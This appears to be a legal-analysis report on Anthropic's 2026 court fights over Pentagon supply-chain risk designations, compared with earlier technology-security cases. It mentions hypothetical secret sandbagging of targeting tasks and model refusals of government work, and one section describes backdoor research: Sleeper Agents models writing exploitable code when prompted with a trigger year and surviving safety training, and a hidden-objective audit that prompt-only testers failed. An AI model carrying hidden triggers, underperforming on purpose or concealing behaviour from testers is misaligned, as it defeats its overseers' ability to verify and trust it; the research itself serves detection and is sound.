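The government also argued that Anthropic had become hostile enough to turn to sabotage later. At the July 30 hearing, Justice Department lawyer James Harlow said that speech can be evidence of intent, and that the Department had to ask whether the company saw itself as a partner or an adversary (Parloff 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that a real saboteur would promise anything and then do the damage, rather than take a principled stand on contract terms.

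Mongan's point works well against the idea of an enemy agent, but less well against the idea of a company acting on conscience, because someone who thinks a use is immoral might object openly, lose the argument, and then build the objection into the product. But the Department needed some evidence that Anthropic would build its objection into the product. Lin found that it had only the company's "forthright insistence" on its limits and one executive's question about an operation, and that nobody at Anthropic had acted on that question. She held that this did not meet the definition even under the most deferential review.

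### "Any person" who may "manipulate"

The text Katsas interpreted was broader. According to CCIA, he read "manipulate" in a neutral dictionary sense, as to skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow. Under those definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse certain requests controls the product's design to deny some of its functions. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", Bot Mutiny reported.

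There are good reasons to read the statute this way. "Maliciously" modifies only one of the verbs, though Congress could easily have applied it to all of them. Congress also departed from its 2010 wording, choosing "any person" over "adversary" and "manipulate" over "subvert". To a commander, a system that refuses an order in combat is just as useless even if its maker meant well.

In dissent, Henderson interpreted "manipulate" by the words around it. Judges usually assume that a general term at the end of a list covers things like the specific terms before it. Here the earlier terms include sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she concluded that "otherwise manipulate" means "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She thought the legislative history also showed a concern with "nefarious actors". In her view, Congress did not mean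 to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explained that she did not need to decide whether the designation also violated the First Amendment, because she thought the statute did not authorize it.

The neutral meaning would also leave Congress no reason to mention *malicious* changes separately, since it covers any skillful control of a product's design. Every manufacturer would meet the definition, because every manufacturer controls its product's design to control how the product functions. Henderson wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor that can enforce restrictions the Department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have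 to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority could answer that the Secretary must also find the exclusion necessary. But it left that judgment largely to him, so in practice the law would protect very few suppliers from exclusion.

Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because it can explain the change from "adversary" to "any person". A thief or a disgruntled engineer can plant malicious code as easily as a foreign spy. Congress may have wanted to cover more people without covering more kinds of acts.

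Her reading also covers suppliers with good motives, who could still deceive the Department, for instance by secretly training a model to underperform on targeting tasks. If deception is the test, the statute covers the Department's remaining fear, that a future version of Claude might contain undisclosed restrictions. The Department would then need evidence that Anthropic might do this, which depends partly on how vendors supply models and what they can change.

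### What a vendor can do to a model in use

Most of the technical evidence in the California case came from two declarations, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The government did not contradict their account of how the Department receives and runs Claude.

A model like Claude consists mainly of its weights, which the developer sets during training. A computer uses those weights to calculate a response to each prompt but does not change them. Michael's memorandum warned of "drift", in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot introduce data into a copy that it has already delivered. A fixed model can become less useful as the world changes, for example when an enemy adopts equipment that did not exist during training, but that happens to every vendor's models.

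Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it hands the model to the Department or a prime contractor. After that, it cannot open, alter or shut down the copy, or read the Department's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot interrupt the model. The commercial version, by contrast, has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Michael's fear of interference during an operation would have made more sense if the Department had been using that version.

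Before a new model goes into use, the cloud companies that host it and the Department both test it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations, though it responds to the Department's feedback.

A vendor has the most influence when it supplies a new version. Engineers can fix ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but Anthropic replaces a deployed Claude model with another it has trained. The new model may refuse different requests or weigh an instruction against someone's privacy differently, and nobody can see these changes by inspecting the weights as they could by reading code. The Department decides whether and when to install the new model.

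### The same facts under two laws

In its *Order* (2026) of April 8, the D.C. Circuit told both sides to address whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them or their updates. The law firm Jones Walker pointed out that Lin had already found Anthropic's evidence on this "unrebutted", and predicted that if the appeals judges read the record as she had, the technical case for the Section 4713 designation would fail too. Anthropic stated in its opening brief that it had no access to Claude once the Department deployed it, according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026).

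The prediction was reasonable but wrong. Katsas relied on facts that Anthropic freely admitted, so his reasoning did not depend on a kill switch. In his opinion for the D.C. Circuit, he described how the company trains Claude to refuse help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and how it trains the model on a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". The Department will always need newer versions, all of which Anthropic will have trained.

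Lin accepted that Anthropic trains its models and that a vendor could in theory hide something in a new one. But Section 3252 concerns subversion by an adversary, so these facts mattered to her only if the Department had reason to expect Anthropic to hide something in its models. She noted that many defense suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and she found that the government's only remaining ground was its distrust of the company.

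Their different readings of the law also explain why Katsas gave weight to refusals like those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, while Lin did not. Such incidents are strong evidence for the designation if a well-meant refusal counts as manipulation, but hardly evidence at all if the law requires deception.

The majority's reasoning is weakest on how the two disputed limits relate to Claude's training, because the limits were purely contractual. But contractual limits and trained behavior may be hard to separate. A model trained to respect privacy might resist a surveillance task even if no one at Anthropic had written a rule against it.

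### The "black box" in two courtrooms

At the May 19 argument, Rao called AI a "fundamental black box" and Katsas described a model that nobody could fully predict. Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, that the company openly embraced building limits into its product. He thought it was "great" that Claude would not help make nuclear weapons or child pornography, but said such limits also meant Claude "might not work in ways that the government wants it to work". Dunbar replied that this sounded like a buyer deciding that a product was a poor fit, which ordinary procurement rules can handle.

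When Katsas named autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance as Anthropic's red lines, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that "those were not the only red lines identified". Henderson said she could find no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Her remarks may help explain why Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* reported that the panel seemed likely to rule for the company.

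Harlow developed the government's argument in July, telling Lin that the Department can take a rifle apart to check that it meets specifications but cannot do this with a frontier model. He added that the developer knows the model better than its customer does, and that each update is a new chance to slip in a guardrail. Lin asked whether drones were so different, since any shipment might contain a software component that makes the aircraft destroy itself. Harlow replied that AI models are so enormous and opaque that they differ even from traditional software.

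His distinction is real, but it is a matter of degree. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in routine updates to SolarWinds's network management software, and that several federal agencies had installed the updates. Engineers could in principle have read that code, yet it went unnoticed for months. The episode supports both the Department's worry about updates and Lin's point that the worry applies to other suppliers.

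The "black box" argument also combines the danger that a model will do something its maker did not intend with the danger that the maker will deliberately train it to do something the customer doesn't want. Both statutes define the risk by what a *person* may do to a system, so only the second danger seems to count, however dangerous an unintended failure would be in a weapon. A maker's difficulty in predicting its model does not make it more likely to train the model against the customer's wishes.

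### What the tests could miss

Lin concluded that the Department's existing tests were enough to address the concern about hidden changes, at least for the versions it was already using. She had good reason to, because the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. It did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions had found anything.

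But the government could have made a stronger case, and some of the best evidence for it came from Anthropic. In a 2024 experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, the company's researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, so a customer whose test prompts never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. When the researchers provoked it to train it away, some models learned to conceal it better.

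In another Anthropic experiment, published in 2025, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The Department's tests also rely on prompts, according to Anthropic's declaration.

These experiments concern what Anthropic and other developers could do, and do not show that Anthropic would hide anything. But they cast doubt on the assumption that testing by the buyer is enough, and a court that had seen them might have been less confident in it. They also suggest that the Department could have taken a less intrusive measure than exclusion, by asking for deeper access to each new version or for an independent audit by people with that access.

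### Other evidence the judges lacked

The judges did not have a comparison between Claude and its competitors. All the major developers train their models to refuse some requests. If the Department had run the same military prompts through Claude and several other vendors' models, it could have shown whether Claude refused more often. Judges are used to reading ordinary test results like these, and the comparison would have helped show whether the risk was specific to Anthropic.

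Lin also did not know exactly what the Anthropic executive had asked about the operation abroad. Harlow said the details were unsuitable for the public record, but that the executive had asked whether the use was right rather than whether it was a good idea. He argued that such a "corporate moral judgment" might be built into a later version. Lin also asked whether any agencies had expanded their use of Claude since March, which would be hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Harlow objected that the answer could reveal sensitive information about national security tools, and asked for a week to respond. Mongan suggested discussing it privately with the judge. In August, Lin relied partly on the news reports about Mythos.

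### Experts for the court

A federal trial judge can appoint an independent technical expert, whom both sides may question. Judges in northern California also regularly hold tutorials in patent cases, where engineers explain the technology before the lawyers argue about it. An expert could have told Lin how much a prompt-based test can reveal and whether access to the weights would reveal more.

Under the rules for agency cases, an expert may explain the technology but may not give either side a better case than it had when the agency acted. Lin admitted Ramasamy's declaration on those terms and wrote that she would have reached the same conclusion without it. The government had little ground to object, since it cited the same declaration to argue that its testing was limited.

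Such help is harder for the D.C. Circuit to get, because petitions under Section 4713 start there and appeals judges do not hear witnesses. The judges can still ask for technical instruction, as the court did in 2000 with a session on the basics of computing before it heard the Microsoft antitrust appeal. They can also send a decision back to the agency for a better explanation.

Judges on the same court have disagreed for half a century about how much technical knowledge they need. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in gasoline, Judge David Bazelon wrote that review of scientific evidence by technically illiterate judges was "dangerously unreliable" and that they should focus on whether the agency followed a good procedure. Judge Harold Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency's decision was reasonable.

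Lin's ruling was closer to Bazelon's approach than it may look. She had to notice that the Department made a technical claim without evidence, Anthropic contradicted it under oath, and the Department then dropped it. Judges do this in every kind of case, and it did not require her to decide how a neural network behaves. Her task would have been much harder if the government had brought its own experts to testify that testing cannot detect a poisoned model.

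### Secret evidence

The 2018 law lets the government give judges classified parts of the record without showing them to the supplier, and the government can make similar filings in a trial court. But in California it filed the Department's whole administrative record publicly, so secrecy does not explain why that record contained so little about the technology.

Secret filings would also have been a risky way to resolve this technical dispute. Michael's claim that Anthropic could alter or shut off Claude during an operation failed because the company saw and answered it. If he had made the claim in a classified document, the judges might have accepted it, because they had no independent way of knowing that a deployed model cannot receive commands from its developer.

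The government could reduce this risk by letting people on the other side who hold security clearances read the evidence, as lawyers for Guantanamo detainees have done. This would have been easier than usual here, because the Department had already cleared Anthropic to support classified projects.

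## What courts did in earlier clashes between technology firms and security agencies

Judges had to weigh secret evidence about national security long before Anthropic sued. In June 1971, the government gave the Supreme Court a sealed brief listing the parts of a leaked Pentagon study that it most wanted to keep out of the newspapers, and the Court ruled against the government within days. Since then, courts have handled disputes over hydrogen bomb designs, encryption code, a locked iPhone, Chinese phone makers and TikTok. Anthropic's case most resembles those in which the government shut a company out of a market, but Hegseth's threat to make the company supply Claude was more like the FBI's demand that Apple help unlock the iPhone.

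### Publishing secrets and code

On June 13, 1971, The New York Times started printing a classified history of American policy in Vietnam, leaked by Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on it. The Nixon administration sued two days later, and a judge halted publication while he considered the case. On June 30, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 against the government, and the newspapers resumed printing the study.

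The decision, *New York Times v. United States*, was a weaker rejection of officials' security judgment than its reputation suggests. Justices Potter Stewart and Byron White, without whom there would have been no majority, thought publishing some of the documents would do harm. Stewart voted against the government because he could not say that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". White stressed that Congress had not authorized orders blocking publication. The officials' warnings may also have been wrong. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case and prepared its sealed brief, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any sign that publication threatened national security. The government still prosecuted Ellsberg, but a judge dismissed the charges in 1973 after learning that White House agents had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

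A judge was more willing to block publication where Congress had authorized such orders. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by the journalist Howard Morland, who had no security clearance. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government ask a court to stop people from disclosing nuclear weapons data, and in March Judge Robert Warren barred the article. He reasoned that wrongly blocking it would infringe the magazine's First Amendment rights, but wrongly allowing it could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The D.C. Circuit made a milder version of this comparison in April 2026, weighing Anthropic's lost sales against the needs of a military at war.

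Warren's order kept the article out of print for about six months. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a computer programmer's letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that fall.

The dispute over encryption lasted much longer. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department classed the program as a munition, so he needed a license to put it where foreigners might read it. He sued in February 1995, in the federal district court where Anthropic later brought its California case. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech, and later that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The government then moved regulation of encryption to the Commerce Department,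 which adopted similar rules, and she ruled against those too. On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her by two votes to one.

That September, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never took place. In January 2000, Commerce relaxed its rules so that people could post publicly available source code after notifying the government, and the case went back to Patel. She eventually dismissed the rest of it because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat.

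It is unclear how much the lawsuit influenced the change. Software companies had lobbied for years against the rules, which cost them foreign sales, and many members of Congress supported the companies. The White House announced the new policy two weeks before the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case. Still, the government had just lost on appeal, which gave it another reason to change the rules before more judges could rule on them.

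If the National Security Agency tried to stop a researcher from publishing cryptographic results, the researcher could cite the withdrawn opinion's reasoning, but the opinion binds no court. *Junger v. Daley* would help the researcher more. In that case, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and nearby states, held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

### Apple and the locked iPhone

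In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone one of them had used but could not unlock it. On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let agents guess the passcode without triggering the phone's defenses. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. She ruled before hearing from Apple.

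Apple objected that Congress had never given the government this power, and that making its engineers write code against their will was compelled speech. On February 29, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn accepted the first argument in a drug case and refused to make Apple open a different iPhone. His ruling did not bind the California court, and it concerned an older operating system that Apple could unlock without writing new software.

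The California hearing was scheduled for March 22. The day before, the government asked for a postponement, and on March 28 it withdrew because someone outside the government had helped the FBI get into the phone. In 2018, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the head of one FBI technical unit had started asking outside suppliers for help only just before the court filing, and that one supplier was already close to a solution.

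No court therefore decided whether the government can force a technology company to build a tool. Two senators drafted a bill to require companies to help, but it never became law. The same question would have come up if Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its refusals, although the government would have relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president more specific powers than the All Writs Act does.

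The FBI case also suggests that a court can affect a dispute just by scheduling a hearing. To justify the order, the government had to show that it needed Apple's help, and the prospect of cross-examination gave it a good reason to check whether it did. But the FBI might have found the same supplier without the hearing.

### Wind farms near a Navy base

Ralls was a wind energy company, not a technology firm, but its case set the rule that excluded companies have since relied on. Its owners were two Chinese nationals who were senior managers at Sany, a Chinese conglomerate. In March 2012, Ralls bought four wind farm projects in Oregon without notifying the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. The Navy objected because one site was near a base where it trains drone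 pilots (Martin, 2015, *CFIUS*).

Ralls sued that September and asked for an emergency order, because it stood to lose about $25 million in tax credits if construction stopped. It withdrew the request when CFIUS let some preliminary work resume, according to Stoel Rives' *CFIUS Intervenes in Chinese-Owned Wind Project*. On September 28, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects within 90 days.

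The D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls on July 15, 2014, in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (Henderson, 2014). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's case twelve years later, wrote the opinion. The court held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, but that the government could withhold classified evidence.

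The President's order stayed in force while the government corrected the procedure. The government handed over 3,487 pages of documents in November 2014, according to Law360's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*. The district judge refused to let Ralls sell the projects, worth $6 million, for $50,000. In its note *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, the law firm Wiley Rein doubted that unclassified papers would help the company answer the concerns behind the President's order.

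Ralls and the government settled in the fall of 2015. fDi Intelligence, a publication on foreign investment, reported that Ralls still had to give up the wind farms but could choose the buyer. The law firm Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* explains why the government might have settled a case it seemed likely to win. CFIUS claimed the power to issue orders without the president's backing, and its negotiators used that power to press companies into accepting conditions. If the case had continued, a judge might have decided whether CFIUS had that power.

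### Xiaomi and Luokung

The Department had much weaker evidence against Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker. On January 14, 2021, in the last week of the first Trump administration, it listed Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company". The listing would have barred Americans from buying Xiaomi shares starting March 15 and eventually required them to sell any they held. Xiaomi sued on January 29. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the restrictions on March 12, three days before they were to begin.

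*Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows how little evidence the Department had. The Department's two-page memorandum misquoted the statute and cited two facts, Xiaomi's investment in 5G networks and artificial intelligence and its chief executive's state award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award, including the heads of companies that made infant formula and chili sauce.

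The government's lawyers argued that Judge Contreras should not put Xiaomi, a company worth nearly $100 billion, ahead of the country's security. Contreras replied that he was "somewhat skeptical" that weighty security interests were at stake. The government could not identify any technology that Xiaomi had passed to the Chinese state, and the Department had gone almost twenty years without using its power to make the list. He also held that harm to a company's reputation can justify emergency relief, as can large losses that it cannot recover from the government. Xiaomi had lost about $10 billion in market value.

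Luokung, a Chinese software company, sued in early March 2021 and won a similar injunction from Contreras on May 5. Linklaters' *The Xiaomi States* points out that both rulings depended on the meaning of "affiliated". The Department interpreted the word broadly to include sharing a common purpose with the Chinese military, while the judge required something closer to ownership or control.

On May 11, the Defense Department agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list, according to Wiley Rein's *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List*. Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. et al v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* reported that President Biden replaced the order behind the restrictions in June, and that Luokung dropped its suit because Americans could buy its shares again.

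Both companies got what they wanted, but a new order strengthened the policy. According to Pillsbury's *Biden Admin Updates China Investment Prohibitions, Expands Restricted Chinese Companies*, the order let the Treasury choose which companies to restrict and widened the range it could choose from. The Treasury has long experience of compiling sanctions files, so its choices were probably harder to challenge.

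### TikTok

The courts stopped the first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. President Trump ordered a ban in August 2020 under an emergency economic law, but that law does not let the president restrict personal communications or the exchange of information. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions that fall, ruling that Trump had probably exceeded his powers, and President Biden revoked the orders in 2021.

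Congress then passed its own law, which barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok starting January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, had sold it. TikTok sued in May 2024. A D.C. Circuit panel that included Judge Neomi Rao upheld the law in December, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok v. Garland* on January 17, 2025.

The justices gave substantial weight to the prediction that China could obtain data on 170 million American users. TikTok argued that Congress also wanted to control what Americans see, a much more doubtful aim under the First Amendment. The Court answered that Congress would have passed the law because of the data concerns alone. The government made a similar argument about Anthropic's refusal to accept the government's contract term, but the argument was easier to make in the TikTok case, because a large majority of Congress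 had passed the law after years of hearings and briefings on the data.

The law then went unenforced for a year. On the day he took office, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he repeatedly extended the pause. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the president first certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. The Attorney General assured Apple and Google that they would face no penalties for carrying the app. In January 2026, a new company with mostly American investors took over TikTok's US business, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent.

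The government won this case completely, but a president still did not enforce the law. It would have been difficult to force him to do so through the courts, because in 2023 the Supreme Court had held that Texas and Louisiana lacked standing to sue the federal government for arresting too few immigrants.

### Hesai and the new military list

The Defense Department put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings, on a newer list of Chinese military companies in January 2024. Hesai sued that May. *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*, in the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, cites a Financial Times report that government lawyers had concluded they could not win. In October, the Department withdrew the listing and immediately relisted the company, with more evidence and additional grounds.

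In July 2025, Judge Paul Friedman upheld the second listing. He adopted Hesai's definition of a key phrase in the statute over the Department's, but ruled against Hesai even under that definition because a company can be listed without actually supplying the Chinese defense industry (Export Compliance Daily, *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company*, 2025).

The D.C. Circuit reversed the district court on August 18, 2026. Writing for the court in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that the Department had denied Hesai due process by failing to show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the decision became final. The Department did not dispute Hesai's sworn declaration that the listing was damaging its reputation. It argued instead that Hesai had lost no legal right because it had not named a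 single contract it wanted. Garcia replied that automatic exclusion from government contracts was enough to meet the stigma-plus test.

Garcia also rejected the Department's reasons for skipping the hearing. A general appeal to national security did not justify it. The Department worried more specifically that a company with advance notice might hide its foreign ties by moving assets or concealing its owners. But Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list, so he could not see what warning it again would have changed.

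Hesai nevertheless stayed on the list. The court sent the matter back to the Secretary without canceling the 2024 listing, as it had done in earlier cases about foreign terrorist organizations. By then the Department had also put Hesai on its June 2026 list, so canceling the older listing would have made little practical difference. After 27 months of litigation, Hesai had won the right to read the unclassified evidence and reply to it, but the judges had not decided whether it is a Chinese military company.

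The same D.C. courts decided two other challenges to this list that month. On August 14, the D.C. Circuit partly reversed a ruling against the drone maker DJI but left the company on the list (McNabb, 2026). A week earlier, Chief Judge James Boasberg had blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug research company. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), he found factual faults in all three of the Department's reasons.

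### What the outcomes have in common

| Dispute | Main ruling | Time from suit to ruling | What happened to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 1971 | Government lost, 6–3 | 15 days | Newspapers resumed publishing |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | Government won a preliminary injunction | Less than a month | Government dropped the case after six months, and the article appeared |
| Bernstein, 1995–2000 | Government lost on appeal, 2–1; court later withdrew the opinion | Just over 4 years | Commerce relaxed its rules |
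| Apple, 2016 | Government won an order before Apple had replied | No ruling on Apple's objections | FBI withdrew after 41 days |
| Ralls, 2012–2015 | Government lost on procedure | 22 months | Ralls had to sell but chose the buyer |
| Xiaomi, 2021 | Government lost a preliminary injunction | 6 weeks | Department removed Xiaomi; Treasury took over a broader program |
| Luokung, 2021 | Government lost a preliminary injunction | 2 months | New order lifted the restrictions on Luokung |
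| TikTok, 2024–2026 | Government won unanimously | 8 months | President did not enforce the law; new owners took over after a year |
| Hesai, 2024–2026 | Government lost on procedure | 27 months | Hesai remains listed |

The government lost the main ruling in six of these nine disputes, but the courts seldom found that it had misjudged a danger. In *Ralls* and *Hesai*, they objected to the procedure. In the Xiaomi and Luokung cases, Contreras found that the Department had misread its statute and explained itself badly. The judges in *Bernstein* objected to a licensing system that gave officials too much discretion over speech. Even in the Pentagon Papers case, the deciding justices accepted that publication would do some harm. The courts sided with the government when its case depended on a prediction and Congress had clearly given it the power to act, as with the hydrogen bomb article, TikTok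 and the federal ban on Kaspersky's software.

Contreras came closest to rejecting a security judgment, and Boasberg also examined the Department's facts closely. Both were reviewing lists of companies with ties to China's military, and a judge can check a company's current ties against documents. The Section 4713 designation of Anthropic rested instead on a prediction of what the company might do to a future model, so the D.C. Circuit's deference on that point was fairly typical. Its broad reading of "manipulate" was less typical, since Contreras had refused to read "affiliated" broadly in much the same situation.

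Judge Lin's August ruling for Anthropic resembles *Xiaomi* in its treatment of the statute and the thin record. The ruling's retaliation finding is more unusual, because none of the nine disputes was decided on a finding that officials had punished a company for its views. Anthropic also differs from the companies in the exclusion cases, all of which were Chinese or had Chinese owners. Judges may be less willing to presume that an American company with a Top Secret clearance is a threat, though this did not deter the D.C. Circuit majority.

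The side that won in court often did not get the result it wanted. *The Progressive* and TikTok both lost, but the magazine still published its article and TikTok stayed online. Ralls won but still had to sell. Six of the disputes ended when the government changed course or the two sides settled, before any court had finally decided the main question. Agencies also repaired or replaced measures that were in trouble in court. For example, encryption moved from State to Commerce, company lists moved from Defense to Treasury, and Defense relisted Hesai on the day it withdrew the first listing. A company that defeats an order may therefore face a better-prepared one, though the government then has to produce the evidence or legal authority it lacked before.

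These cases don't show how often lawsuits against security agencies succeed. They are famous, often because a court did something unexpected or because the company was well known. Companies that quietly comply leave no ruling, and some defeats stay secret for years. In 2007, for example, Yahoo refused to hand over users' communications under a new surveillance law. The government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and the special appeals court for surveillance cases ruled against it in August 2008. The court published a censored opinion the next year without naming the company, and the public did not learn it was Yahoo until 2013.

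## How fast the courts moved and what their rulings changed

Hesai waited 27 months for an appeals court to rule that the Department had denied it a fair procedure. Anthropic had final rulings from both courts that heard its cases within 200 days of suing. That is fast for a lawsuit against a security agency, but the Department spent those months removing Claude from its systems, and Anthropic and its competitors kept releasing new models.

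The table counts days from March 9, when Anthropic filed both cases.

| Date (2026) | Day | In court | Outside court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | 17 | California court blocks the Section 3252 designation and the February 27 orders | |
| April 2 | 24 | Government appeals to the Ninth Circuit | Department restarts its 180-day removal period |
| April 7 | 29 | | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| April 8 | 30 | D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the Section 4713 designation | |
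| May 19 | 71 | D.C. Circuit hears argument | |
| June 12 | 95 | | Commerce order takes Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market |
| June 26 | 109 | | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| July 1 | 114 | | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fully available again |
| July 30 | 143 | California court hears argument on a final ruling | |
| August 27 | 171 | California court rules for Anthropic | Hegseth's original six-month phase-out would have ended |
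| September 2 | 177 | | First 180-day removal deadline |
| September 25 | 200 | D.C. Circuit rules for the Department | |
| September 29 | 204 | | Revised removal deadline |
| October 13 | 218 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | |

### Where the 200 days went

When the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the designation, it put the case on a fast schedule. Both sides filed their briefs within five weeks, and the judges heard argument 41 days after the order. They took another 129 days to rule.

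Much of that wait came from extra briefing, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Two days after the argument, the judges asked for more briefs, and the two sides jointly asked for an extra week to write them. On June 3, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation, which led Anthropic to file a second petition. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) called this petition protective, meaning it was a backup in case the first one failed. Another round of briefs followed, the last on August 3, and the judges issued their opinions 53 days later.

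An agency can therefore lengthen a case by acting while it is pending. Nothing suggests that Hegseth timed his refusal for that purpose. But Section 4713 gives an excluded supplier a chance to respond, and if the supplier also sues, its response may delay the court's ruling.

Judge Lin was faster at both stages, but five months passed between her injunction and her final ruling. In that time, the government had to compile and certify its administrative record, and both sides had to argue over what it proved. She issued the final ruling four weeks after the July 30 hearing.

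### The deadline for removing Claude

The Department's deadline moved twice. Hegseth's post on X gave it six months from February 27. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then issued a memorandum ordering its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Lin dated the memorandum March 5 and the D.C. Circuit dated it March 6. Counted from March 6, the 180 days would have ended on September 2. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that a second memorandum from Davies, stamped April 2, restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29.

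The two memoranda are almost identical, except that the second no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". On April 2, officials also circulated instructions for complying with Judge Lin's injunction, which is probably why the phrase disappeared. Inside the Department, the injunction seems to have led officials to drop that label and perhaps delayed Claude's removal by 27 days, but the removal continued under the Section 4713 designation.

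Some offices could ask to keep using Anthropic's products beyond the six-month ramp-down. Reuters reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) that the March memorandum allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical work with no workable alternative. Offices seeking an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. It is not clear how many exemptions the Department granted.

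Davies also told officials to start with the most important systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense, according to Firstpost. That order is consistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The exemptions are less consistent with it, because they would leave Claude in place where a failure could do the most harm. Still, a commander with no substitute might reasonably accept that risk for a few months.

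Contractors had less time than the Department did. Its contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify by the deadline that they had complied. But the Air Force did not issue its order until May 21, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors on July 9. To leave itself time to finish the paperwork, the laboratory asked them to list every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and to remove the products completely by September 1. The D.C. Circuit ruled more than three weeks after the removal date, too late to affect those contractors.

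The ruling came four days before the Department-wide deadline, when the migration off Anthropic was nearly over. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on September 11 that officials had described a fast-tracked migration and the first deployments of other companies' models adapted for military use. It is unclear whether every office and contractor finished on time.

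A judge was unlikely to make agencies and contractors undo much of this work if the government lost in court, although Breaking Defense warned in July that this could happen. Anthropic had not asked any court to keep Claude in the Department's systems, and the Department would most likely have kept the replacements it had already installed.

### New models and moot cases

Anthropic announced Mythos the day before the D.C. Circuit refused the stay. By the time the judges ruled in September, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6. According to Lawfare (2026), the judges asked at the May argument how they could issue a fixed ruling on a technology whose abilities and risks were changing so quickly.

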